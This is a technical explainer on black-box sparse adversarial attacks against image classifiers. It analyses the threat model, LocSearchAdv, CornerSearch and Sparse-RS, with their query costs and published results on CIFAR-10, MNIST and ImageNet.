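# Black-box sparse adversarial attacks by local search and random search

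## The problem: changing a few pixels without seeing inside the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer, although a person would still give the right one. Spam filters had this weakness by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs for neural networks, according to a taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute (NIST, 2025). Much of the research since then concerns attacks that change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. A sparse adversarial attack instead changes only a handful of pixels, each by any amount. The changed pixels often appear as bright specks, but a person can still easily tell what the image shows.

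*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) likens changing a few pixels to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. The sticker comparison is loose, because a sticker covers one connected patch, whereas a sparse attacker may scatter the changed pixels anywhere in the image.

### Which images the attacker may produce

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. In the sparse threat model the attacker may change at most k pixels, and each of them may take any valid colour. Take a colour image x with d pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue channel between 0 and 1, and let x′ be the altered image. Croce and Hein count the changed pixels with the pixel L0 norm:

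$$\|x'-x\|_0=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ \max_{j=1,2,3}\ \mathbb{1}[x'_{ij}\neq x_{ij}]$$

The inner maximum is 1 if any channel of pixel i changes and 0 otherwise, so a changed pixel counts once no matter how many of its channels change. The attacker must keep the sum at or below k, the sparsity budget.

Some papers count in feature space, where each changed channel counts separately and the maximum in the formula becomes a sum. This is a different threat model. An attacker allowed 50 features can fully recolour 16 pixels and change two more channels, or change one channel in each of 50 pixels. Any image within k features of the original is also within k pixels of it, but the converse is false, so the same k gives a weaker attacker in feature space. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) ran their random-search attack on VGG, a standard image classifier, with photographs from the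 ImageNet collection. The classifier was still right on 1.8% of the images when the attack could change 50 pixels, and on 7.2% when it could change 50 features. A result "at k = 50" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether k counts pixels or features, and results from the two spaces should not be ranked together.

The set of allowed images is enormous. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. The number of ways to pick 50 of them is

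$$\binom{50176}{50}\approx\frac{50176^{50}}{50!}\approx\frac{10^{235}}{3\times10^{64}}\approx 3\times10^{170}$$

and this is before any choice of colour. If each chosen pixel may only take one of the eight corner colours, in which every channel is fully off or fully on, the colours multiply the count by 8⁵⁰, to about 5 × 10²¹⁵. Even two pixels allow 1.26 billion pairs. Croce and colleagues gave their untargeted attacks 10,000 tries per image.

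*SegPAR* (2026), which applies sparse attacks to image segmentation, describes finding the influential pixels as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. This hardness concerns the worst case and finding the right pixels exactly, but an attacker needs only one set of pixels that works, and a fragile classifier may have many such sets.

### What the attacker sees and wants

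A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read the outputs, like a customer of a cloud service. Sending one image and reading its output is one query, and the attacker usually has a query budget, a maximum number of queries for each image attacked. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes in its formal statement of the task that one step of a search may use several queries.

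Black-box access itself comes in two grades. In a score-based attack the attacker reads the scores or probabilities that the model assigns to the classes; in a label-only attack, just the winning class. An early paper on the subject has one of each. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, first recolour pixels at random, which requires only the label, and then turn to a local search that also reads the probability of the true class. (A further black-box route is to attack a substitute model with gradients and hope that the result carries over to the real one. It involves no search of the target and falls outside the family of attacks discussed here.)

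The value of scores is easiest to see through the margin, the true class's score minus the highest other score. With f for the scores and y for the true class,

$$m(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x')$$

The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the margin from 3.1 to 2.4. The label stays the same, but a score-based attacker learns that the change helped. A label-only attacker sees only the sign of the margin, so it can't tell a near miss from any other failed attempt.

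An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, so it only needs to push the margin below zero. In a targeted attack, the model must output one particular wrong class. For this, Croce and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy of the target class, a loss that falls as the model's probability for that class rises. Targeted attacks can be far harder. One of the rival attacks in their tests, which estimated gradients from queries, could change 150 pixels and succeeded on 68.1% of images for VGG when any wrong class counted. With a randomly drawn target class, it succeeded on 0.4%, even with ten times as many queries.

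Attacks also differ in what they treat as fixed. A fixed-budget attack takes k as given and looks for any success within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest number of changed pixels that flips the answer:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x')<0$$

The minimum-norm form is more informative, since one run per image yields a success count for every k. It is also harder, because the attacker must continue after the first success, or start with too few pixels and add more. With a fixed budget, changing fewer than k pixels doesn't improve the score. Croce and colleagues always change all k, reasoning that larger changes should cause a misclassification sooner. Comparisons at a fixed k therefore somewhat disadvantage attacks designed to change as few pixels as possible.

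### Two ways to count a success

Papers report the outcome of an attack using two easily confused measures. Among images the model classified correctly before the attack, the success rate is the share it misclassifies afterward. The robust error is the share of all test images that the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it already got wrong. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

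One run of Sparse-RS, against VGG with k = 50, has a success rate of 97.6% and a robust error of 98.2%. Croce and colleagues used 500 images, and their percentages for several attacks on this network are consistent with only one starting point: VGG was right on 379 images and wrong on 121 before anybody touched them. Sparse-RS broke 370 of the 379, which is 97.6%. Add the 121 old mistakes and the model is wrong on 491 of 500, which is 98.2%. Nine images survived, a robust accuracy of 1.8%. In general, if e is the model's error before the attack and s the success rate,

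$$\text{robust error}=e+(1-e)\,s$$

The difference is under one point here because the attack broke nearly every image, but it grows as attacks get weaker. Another black-box attack in the same tests broke 127 of the 379 images, a success rate of 33.5%, and its robust error was 49.6%. An attack that did nothing would have a robust error of 24.2%. Robust error is the natural measure of how well a model holds up under attack, but it can make a poor attack look effective if the model was already inaccurate.

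### Why a gradient step and a projection fit badly

An attacker who has the model's weights can use projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss, then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest allowed image. This works well when the limit is on how much each channel may change, because the allowed images then form a box and projection only has to clip each value to its allowed range.

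The set of images that change at most k pixels is not convex. With k = 50, two allowed images can each change 50 pixels with none in common, and their average then changes 100. Croce and Hein still worked out how to project onto this set. For each pixel, they compute how much closer the projected image comes to the desired one if that pixel keeps its change. They then keep the k pixels with the largest gain and reset the rest to their original colours. On a 224 by 224 image with k = 50, each step therefore resets 50,126 pixels. Changes to those pixels can't build up over several steps, so a pixel outside the chosen 50 has to overtake one of them in a single step to be kept.

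Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, report that this attack, PGD₀, is very likely to get trapped in local maxima of the loss. Their own white-box attack keeps a continuous score for every pixel and changes the k pixels with the highest scores, so progress can accumulate between steps. It still stalls, because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the top k the same, so they redraw the scores at random when the chosen pixels stay the same for three iterations in a row.

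There is a second difficulty, and it would remain even with a perfect projection. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, whereas a sparse attacker may turn a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the error. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, v the change to that pixel's channels, C the number of channels and λ a constant that limits how fast the gradient varies as the pixel changes. The prediction for the change in margin, Δm, is the inner product of g and v, and

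$$|\Delta m-\langle g,v\rangle|\le \lambda C/2$$

In ordinary PGD, one can shrink the step until the gradient's prediction is good. Here v stays large, and so does the possible error. The bound shows only that predictions may be bad, so the paper also measured them during actual searches. On nine adversarially robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 (a set of 32 by 32 images in ten classes), the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. Gradients therefore predicted this effect poorly, though they were rather better for some narrower tasks, such as choosing a pixel's colour once its location is settled.

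### Searching by trial: proposal and acceptance

The alternative is to try a change, look at the score and decide whether to keep it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes every pixel-sparse attack, with or without gradients, as a local search with two parts, a proposal and an acceptance rule. The current state is the set of pixels that differ from the original image (the support), together with their colours. The proposal generates a new candidate from that state, and the acceptance rule determines whether the search moves to it.

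Croce and colleagues use random search, which draws each candidate at random and accepts it only if it lowers the loss. The idea dates back to at least 1963. It suits sparse attacks because the candidates can be drawn to stay within the pixel budget. Swapping one changed pixel for another keeps the number of changed pixels at exactly k, so the search doesn't need a projection step.

A toy case shows the mechanics. An image has six grey pixels, A to F, the attacker may turn two of them white, and the margin starts at 4.5. Whitening B lowers it by 3, D by 2, F by 1 and A by 0.5. E has no effect, C raises the margin by 1, and the effects add up. The attacker knows none of this. Of the 15 possible pairs only B and D bring the margin below zero. Starting from A and F and swapping one pixel at a time at random, the search might go like this:

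| Query | Candidate | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, F | 3.0 | starting point |
| 2 | C, F | 4.5 | reject, keep A, F |
| 3 | A, B | 1.0 | accept |
| 4 | A, E | 4.0 | reject, keep A, B |
| 5 | B, D | −0.5 | accept, attack succeeds |

The acceptance rule matters most at query 4. A search that accepted every proposal would have dropped B there, and the same next swap, replacing A with D, would have left it at D and E with a margin of 2.5.

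Keeping what works is also how a search can cope with numbers like 10¹⁷⁰. Suppose, as the same paper does, that an image has d pixels of which h are helpful, and that the attack succeeds once the support contains r helpful ones. If j are already there, a random swap makes progress when it drops one of the k − j useless pixels and brings in one of the h − j helpful pixels still outside. The chance of that is (k − j)/k times (h − j)/(d − k). The expected wait is the inverse, and summing the waits gives the expected length of the whole search:

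$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\frac{k(d-k)}{(k-j)(h-j)}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 1,024, k = 20, h = 50 and r = 10, this comes to about 300 steps. An attacker who drew a fresh set of 20 pixels each time would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries.

The calculation relies on the effects of pixels adding up. Real classifiers seem to come close to that, at least for single swaps, where the paper found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 between the true effect of a swap and the sum of its two halves. But this isn't guaranteed for larger groups. If B and D in the toy example each raised the margin alone and lowered it only as a pair, a search starting from A and F would reject every swap that brought in just one of them, and so would never reach the answer. Swapping two pixels at once would reach it, and restarting from another pair or sometimes accepting a worse candidate might too. Evolutionary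 attacks, such as the early one-pixel attack, keep a population of candidates instead of one, but use more queries per round.

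## Greedy local search around promising pixels (2016)

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan first asked whether an attacker who knows nothing about a network can make it misclassify an image by changing a single pixel. They tested Network-in-Network and VGG, two designs that were popular at the time, so we can infer little about current models from their success rates. Their search is still worth studying closely because later attacks changed specific parts of it.

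### RandAdv and critical pixels

Their first attack, RandAdv, picks a pixel at random, changes it strongly and reads the label. The networks take normalised images, in which channel values run from a negative lower limit to a positive upper limit. RandAdv replaces each channel value z of the chosen pixel with

$$p\cdot\operatorname{sign}(z)$$

so a positive value becomes p and a negative one becomes −p. Each trial starts again from the original image. If the change makes the network misclassify the image, the pixel is critical. The number of trials is half the number of pixels, or 512 for a CIFAR-10 image. RandAdv doesn't stop at the first success, because the share of trials that flip the label is also an estimate of the share of critical pixels in the image.

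The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 random test images from each of four datasets, with p set to 1, 5, 10 and 100, and counted only images that the network had classified correctly. Even at p = 1, changing one pixel could make the network classify an automobile as a truck, or a cat as a dog. At p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels tried in CIFAR-10 images were critical. Critical pixels were rarer in the handwritten digits of MNIST, where most of the image is background, and in the 96 by 96 photographs of STL10, where the researchers thought a single pixel might matter less. For ImageNet, they instead changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, using a larger p and trying 5,000 sets per image. The results were similar.

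The 80% figure overstates the threat because most of these images contain pixel values that no real image could have. If valid channel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, a value of 100 is 200 times the upper limit. The first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so one such pixel can outweigh all the others in the sum. The paper acknowledges that these changes could leave the valid range, and its second attack is designed to avoid this.

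Changing one pixel is much less effective when its new colour must be valid. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used a long evolutionary search to find the best pixel and colour for each image. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the search found a critical pixel for 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified test images.

### LocSearchAdv, round by round

The second attack, LocSearchAdv, is the score-based one. It builds up a set of changed pixels over several rounds. With the published settings, it works like this:

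1. Draw 10% of the image's pixels at random as the first candidates.
2. For each candidate, copy the current image, set that one pixel to ±p as in RandAdv, and query the network for the probability of the true class.
3. Select the t = 5 candidates that lower this probability most.
4. Change those five pixels in the current image, this time to valid values, and query the result. If the network gets it wrong, stop.
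5. Otherwise, draw a square around each of the five pixels, reaching 5 pixels in every direction. The pixels in these squares are the next candidates. Go back to step 2, for at most R = 150 rounds.

The valid values in step 4 come from a cyclic rule. It multiplies each channel value by 1.5, and if the result leaves the valid range from a to b, it wraps around to the other end:

$$c(z)=\begin{cases}1.5z+(b-a) & \text{if } 1.5z<a\\ 1.5z-(b-a) & \text{if } 1.5z>b\\ 1.5z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

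If pixel values range from −0.5 to 0.5, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.3, but 0.4 becomes 0.6, which is above the range and wraps around to −0.4. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on the starting value. Values between −1/3 and 1/3 move by at most a sixth of the range, and more extreme values move by at least three quarters of it. A mid-grey pixel hardly changes, even if it looked useful in the test.

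So the search ranks pixels by the effect of one change and then makes a different change. The test shows where the network is sensitive, but not what effect the final colour will have. Step 4 has no acceptance rule, so the new image becomes the current one even if the probability of the true class has gone up.

The test images may also be invalid, because the authors put no limit on p. During the search, they raised p when the average probability of the true class across the test images was close to one and lowered it when the average fell below about 0.3. Adjusting p makes sense for ranking pixels, since a test that barely affects the output can't separate good pixels from bad ones. But an attacker who has to upload ordinary image files can't send a pixel brighter than white. The final adversarial image is valid, but some of the queries used to find it may not be.

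After changing a pixel, the search also waits 30 rounds before it can change that pixel again. Without this rule, it could keep returning to the same few sensitive pixels, because each chosen pixel is at the centre of its own square and immediately becomes a candidate again. The rule appears in the description of the experiments but not in the pseudocode.

The pseudocode also almost certainly sorts in the wrong order. It sorts the test images by the probability of the true class in descending order and takes the first five. This selects the five least damaging pixels, while the text asks for the ones that lower the probability most. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017), a later version of the same work, keeps the descending sort and adds a targeted attack that sorts by the probability of the target class in ascending order,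 which is also backwards.

Nobody can check this against the original program, because neither the code nor the models were available, as Croce and Hein found when they wanted to run the attack. Reimplementations vary. Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py* sorts in ascending order, as intended in the text, but it tests at most 128 candidates a round, stops after 10 rounds by default and leaves out the 30-round exclusion. More seriously, its default mode starts every round from the original image, so changes don't accumulate and the attack never alters more than five pixels. A separate mode, meant to match Foolbox, carries the changes forward. Foolbox uses 150 rounds by default, according to its *Score-based attacks*. A result for "LocSearchAdv" may therefore come from a much weaker attack than the 2016 original.

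### The cost in queries

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported running times in seconds, but the settings are enough to work out a ceiling on queries. A tenth of a 224 by 224 image is 5,017 pixels, and the first round spends one query on each. By the authors' count, each square then holds 10 by 10 pixels, so five squares give up to 500 candidates a round. Checking the label after each round adds 150 queries over a full run:

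$$5{,}017+149\times 500+150=79{,}667$$

The squares in the pseudocode include both edges, so they are really 11 by 11. That makes 605 candidates a round and raises the upper limit to 95,312, though overlaps between squares reduce the actual number.

An attack can use this many queries only if it runs to the last round. Against VGG CNN-S, one of the ImageNet networks, the successful attacks changed 0.43% of the pixels on average, or about 216. At five pixels a round, this takes at least 43 rounds, which use up to about 26,000 queries. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues estimate 75,000 queries per image, from 500 queries in each of 150 rounds. They left out the larger first round, but they also assumed every attack ran all 150 rounds, so their figure is too high for an average.

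In the 2017 version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wrote that the number of changed pixels gives a bound on the average number of queries. Their own algorithm contradicts this, since on ImageNet it makes over 5,000 queries before changing its first five pixels. After that, each changed pixel can add another hundred queries to the next round.

A successful attack took an average of 0.68 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, 12.72 for VGG CNN-S and 73.64 for the deeper VGG-19. These times are hard to convert into query counts because they also depend on the speed of the network and the graphics card. They would therefore be of little use to someone attacking a remote service that charges for each image or limits how many a customer may send.

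### Results on the networks of the time

The paper compares LocSearchAdv with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that computes the gradient once and moves every channel of every pixel by the same amount in the direction the gradient indicates. The comparison uses the best result from aiming FGSM at each possible label in turn. The table gives some of the results as top-1 error, the percentage of test images whose most probable label is wrong. After an attack, this is the same as robust error. Batch normalisation (BN) is a type of layer that rescales a network's internal values.

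| Dataset and network | Error before attack | Error after LocSearchAdv | Error after FGSM | Pixels changed by LocSearchAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network, BN | 11.65 | 97.63 | 70.69 | 3.75 |
| STL10, Network-in-Network, BN | 29.81 | 58.17 | 54.85 | 1.20 |
| STL10, Network-in-Network, no BN | 35.47 | 52.65 | 87.16 | 1.17 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27 | 93.59 | 85.51 | 0.43 |
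| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40 | 72.07 | 85.05 | 0.55 |

These error rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack. Of the images each network originally classified correctly, LocSearchAdv caused 97.3% to be misclassified for the CIFAR-10 network, 84.6% for VGG CNN-S and 47.9% for VGG-19. On STL10, its success rate was 40.4% with batch normalisation and 26.6% without.

The authors had suggested that single pixels matter less in larger images, but that can't fully explain the weak results on STL10. LocSearchAdv did better with the same settings on ImageNet pictures, which have more than five times as many pixels. A network that misclassifies 58% of its images may also classify many of the others correctly by only a narrow margin, which would help any attack.

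LocSearchAdv produced a higher error than FGSM on 15 of the 18 networks tested, but FGSM was a weak baseline because it takes only one step. FGSM found no adversarial images for the four VGG networks with batch normalisation. The paper suggests that batch normalisation may make networks somewhat more resistant. Yet LocSearchAdv raised the error of one of those networks, trained on CIFAR-10, from 11.62% to 97.51%, so adversarial images existed and FGSM failed to find them. This failure could be due to gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't point towards adversarial examples that exist, or to a fault in the implementation. The comparison shows that a black-box search could be effective against these networks, but it doesn't show that gradients were useless.

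With 150 rounds of five pixels each, the sparsity budget k is 750 pixels. This is 1.5% of an ImageNet image, but 73% of a CIFAR-10 image and 96% of an MNIST image, so the budget hardly restricts the attack on small images. The attack stopped as soon as the label changed, normally long before reaching the budget. This may be why the networks had low confidence in their wrong labels. For VGG CNN-S, the average confidence was 0.29, compared with 0.49 after FGSM.

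The attack succeeded less often when its goal was harder. One such goal was to push the true class out of the network's top n predictions. On a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, the attack raised the error from 16.54% to 97.89% for n = 1, the ordinary case. For n = 4, it raised the error from 1.84% to 60.00% and had to change about twice as many pixels as for n = 1, or 7.27% of the image. The 2017 targeted attack was tested with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target. It succeeded on about 40% of images on average, with 71.6% for "bird" and 20.9% for "frog".

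### Saliency maps and adversarial training

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan described their search as an implicit approximation of the gradient, and they tested this idea with saliency maps. A saliency map scores each pixel by the largest absolute derivative of the true class's probability with respect to any of the pixel's channels. Computing it requires access to the network's internals, which LocSearchAdv doesn't have. On ImageNet, the 10% of pixels with the highest scores contained just over 23% of the pixels that the attack changed, compared with the 10% expected if it chose pixels at random.

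The paper's significance test overstates the certainty of the overlap because it treats the 200 pixels as independent draws. The search picks its candidates near earlier choices, so a few lucky starting points can lead it to many salient pixels. The overlap may well be real, but more than three quarters of the chosen pixels still lay outside the top tenth. Some mismatch is to be expected, because gradients predict the effect of large changes poorly.

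They also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and found that it improved resistance to new attacks by only 1 to 2% on average. They said this was because images with a few altered pixels don't represent the distribution of the original data. They gave no further details, and the result doesn't hold in general. Croce and Hein later trained a CIFAR-10 network on images from their own sparse gradient attack, PGD₀. When the attacker could change 10 pixels, the trained network kept a robust accuracy of 46.0% against their strongest attack, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.38% to 82.31%.

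Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan thought a defender might do better by analysing the queries. This seems plausible for their own attack, because it sends hundreds of images in a row that are identical except for one pixel.

### Early choices stay in the image

LocSearchAdv never restores a pixel to its original colour. In the six-pixel toy example, the attacker may whiten two pixels, and the attack succeeds only if those are B and D. Suppose the first random sample contains A, C and F. A greedy search picks F, the best of the three. It can still find B and D afterwards, but it will then have changed three pixels, one more than allowed. A search that swaps pixels could have restored F to its original colour and stayed within the budget.

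The same thing can happen on a real image, where the attack starts with the best five pixels from a random tenth of the image. If those five are poor choices, the attack can only compensate by adding more. It also doesn't remove unnecessary changes at the end, so it can report far more pixels than needed. On CIFAR-10 it changed 38.4 pixels on average, while the later attack CornerSearch needed 2.75 on a retrained network of the same design.

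After the first round, the search looks only near the pixels it has just changed, which assumes that useful pixels lie close together. On a CIFAR-10 image this is a mild restriction, because five squares can cover about half of the image. On a 224 by 224 image they cover around 1%, and the search can move only five pixels further in any direction with each round. If the most useful pixels are on the other side of the image, the search may take many rounds to reach them, changing up to five more pixels in each. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan didn't compare their squares with fresh random candidates, so we can't tell from their results whether the neighbourhood rule helped.

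*GreedyPixel* (2025) is a later greedy search that doesn't use this rule. It goes through the pixels one at a time, in an order based on a substitute model, and tries the possible changes to each by brute force. Sparse attacks can succeed with so few pixels because they are free to recolour each one completely, but *GreedyPixel* limits every change to a small fixed amount.

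## CornerSearch: test every pixel, then combine

CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's 2019 attack, builds every candidate from the original image, which avoids LocSearchAdv's problem with early mistakes. It uses the class scores to try to change the label by modifying as few pixels as possible. It first measures the effect of changing each pixel on its own, then tries combinations of the changes that worked best.

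### Every pixel in eight colours

For a colour image with d pixels, CornerSearch makes 8d test images. Each changes one pixel of the original to one of the eight corner colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta or cyan. A greyscale pixel has only two extremes, so 2d test images are enough.

If the scores varied linearly with a pixel's colour, the best colour would always be a corner, because a linear function on a cube is highest at one of its corners. Neural networks aren't linear, so a colour in between may work better. But an ordinary image file allows 16.7 million colours per pixel, too many for an attacker to try them all.

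If the classifier gets any of the test images wrong, the attack stops with a one-pixel success. Otherwise it ranks the changes. For a test image z, true class y and wrong class r, it computes

$$f_r(z)-f_y(z)$$

and sorts all the changes from the highest value to the lowest. It does this separately for every wrong class, then makes one more list using the largest of these differences, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Ten classes give ten lists. They need no extra queries, since each query returns the scores of all the classes.

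The separate lists matter because changes that favour different classes don't add up. Suppose "cat" leads both "dog" and "truck" by 3 points. One change raises "dog" by 2, and another raises "truck" by 2. Applying either change, or both, cuts the lead to 1. Two changes that each raise "dog" by 2 would flip the label.

### Sampling from the top of the list

CornerSearch then keeps the top N changes in each list and combines them. To make a candidate with n changes, it draws n ranks independently, and rank i comes up with probability

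$$P(Z=i)=\frac{2N-2i+1}{N^2}$$

With N = 100, the first change has a probability of 199/10,000, or 1.99%, and the last 1/10,000, or 0.01%. The probability falls by the same amount at each rank. The top m changes together have a probability of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^2$$

so the top half of the list gets 75% of the draws and the top ten changes get 19%. There is an easier way to picture this distribution: pick two ranks uniformly at random and keep the better one. The formula gives exactly the same probabilities.

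The search starts with n = 2 and makes 1,000 candidates from each list. If none of them changes the label, it moves on to n = 3, and so on up to the sparsity budget k. Any wrong label counts as a success, whichever list the candidate came from.

As the formula stands, a draw can repeat a rank, and two different ranks can be the same pixel in different colours, so a candidate may change fewer than n pixels. Drawing 50 times from a list of 100 gives only about 37 distinct changes on average, so the attack rarely uses its full budget of 50.

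Croce and Hein considered a greedy alternative that would keep the most effective change, test every pixel again on the altered image and repeat. They rejected it because it would take too much computation and depend too heavily on the first few choices. They also pointed out that the network can process independent candidates in large batches, whereas an evolutionary attack must evaluate one generation before it can produce the next.

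The objection that greedy search takes too many queries holds only for large images. On a CIFAR-10 image, another round of single-pixel tests would take 8,192 queries, fewer than the 10,000 that sampling takes to try one more pixel with the published settings. Greedy search could also batch the tests within each round. On a 224 by 224 image, however, it would need 401,408 queries for every added pixel, which is impractical. The stronger argument for sampling is that early mistakes don't carry over. No candidate depends on an earlier one, so a bad draw wastes only one query.

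### What the ranking assumes

CornerSearch measures each change alone, then combines the changes that rank highest. This requires their effects to roughly add up, at least within one list. If they added up exactly, the attacker wouldn't need to sample, because the best candidate with ten pixels would consist of the ten highest-ranked pixels. CornerSearch draws combinations at random, which helps when effects don't add up, but it almost never tests that candidate. Even if the top ten changes are all at different pixels, the chance of drawing exactly those ten is about one in 45 billion. Testing that combination deliberately would take one query per list.

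They offer no protection when a useful pixel isn't on the list. Take an image with six grey pixels, a margin of 2 and an attacker who can only turn pixels white:

| Pixels turned white | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| A | 1.6 |
| B | 1.7 |
| C | 1.8 |
| D | 1.9 |
| E | 2.2 |
| F | 2.2 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.0 |
| E and F | −1.0 |

E and F each make the classifier slightly more confident, but together they change the label. This could happen if the network responds to a bright line that needs both pixels. With N = 4, the list contains only A, B, C and D. Changing all four still leaves the margin at 1.0, so the attack fails however many candidates it draws. With N = 6, E and F would be at the bottom of the list, and a draw of two would pick them about once in 216 tries, so the attack would very probably find them within 1,000 candidates. For a CIFAR-10 image, a list of 100 holds only 1.2%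 of the 8,192 changes tested. Trying every pair of pixels in every pair of corner colours would take 33.5 million queries.

It is hard to say how often real networks behave like this. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, treated the changed pixels as players in a cooperative game. They gave each pixel a Shapley value, its average contribution over all the groups it could join, and compared a group's value as a unit with the sum of its members' values. They found that changed pixels don't contribute independently. In one of their illustrations, two pixels have no direct effect, but together they form a curve that helps to fool the network. Their attacks made small changes across the whole image, so the evidence for sparse attacks is indirect.

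*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does report near-perfect additivity, which supports the assumption, but it measured this only for single swaps on images that a search had already altered. CornerSearch measures changes on the original image and then combines up to 50 of them at once. I expect the assumption to hold well for two or three pixels and less well for dozens, which is roughly what the results suggest.

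### Counting the queries

The single-pixel tests alone take 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 for a 224 by 224 image. The second figure is five times the maximum number of queries LocSearchAdv could make in a whole run on an image of that size.

The combinations can cost far more. Croce and Hein used k = 50 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with some of its classes grouped into nine. They drew 1,000 candidates per list for each number of pixels. If n goes up by one at a time, as in their pseudocode, the limits are:

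| Dataset | Single-pixel tests | Combinations for each value of n | Most queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,568 | 10,000 | 491,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 10,000 | 498,192 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 401,408 | 9,000 | 9,392,408 |

Most runs stop much earlier. A CIFAR-10 image needs at most 18,192 queries if a two-pixel candidate succeeds, whereas an MNIST image that needs seven draws takes up to 61,568. This probably explains why the attack took 9.8 seconds per image on MNIST and only 3.6 on CIFAR-10, even though MNIST images are smaller and need fewer single-pixel tests. On Restricted ImageNet it took 953 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for SparseFool, a white-box attack.

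Later researchers limited their tests of CornerSearch because it needs so many queries and so much time. When Croce and colleagues ran it on the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, they tested only one number of pixels and cut the candidates to 200 per list. It still used 601,408 queries per image, while they limited the other black-box attacks to 10,000. In Zhong and Liu's tests, CornerSearch took 604 minutes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59 for Sparse-RS. They left it out of their tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet because each run would have taken nearly a week on one graphics card. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) used it as a baseline on only 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and left it out of a comparison on traffic signs.

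### Pixel counts against five other attacks

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with five earlier attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They retrained Network-in-Network with batch normalisation, one of the designs from the LocSearchAdv paper, and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They copied LocSearchAdv's figures from its own paper, so those describe a different trained copy of the network. The others ran on the new one:

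- the Pointwise attack, a black-box method that starts from a misclassified image and removes unnecessary changes, with ten restarts
- the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to find a small change spread over many pixels and then prunes it
- SparseFool, which approximates the boundary between classes by a flat surface and measures the total size of the change instead of counting pixels
- JSMA, which uses gradients to pick influential pixels greedily

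In the table, "mean" and "median" are numbers of changed pixels.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST mean | MNIST median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocSearchAdv | 91.39% | 17.56 | – | 97.32% | 38.4 | – |
| Pointwise | 92.35% | 8.82 | 8 | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 87.9% | 46.04 | 44 | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.44 | 12 | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
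| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.92 | 46 | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 9.21 | 7 | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |

CornerSearch has the lowest median pixel count on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, changing two pixels out of 1,024 was enough for at least half of the images it successfully attacked. The white-box attacks needed several times as many pixels despite having access to the gradients, though SparseFool wasn't designed to minimise the pixel count directly. Over ten runs with different random draws, the mean varied by only about 0.05 pixels on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and the medians didn't change.

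On MNIST, the Pointwise attack changed fewer pixels on average than CornerSearch, 8.82 against 9.21, but it failed on 7.65% of the images, while CornerSearch failed on only 2.62%. These means cover only successful attacks. The failures are probably the hardest images, so an attack can lower its mean by failing more often. One way to correct for this is to count each failure as a fixed number of pixels. If that number is above about 16, CornerSearch has the lower mean.

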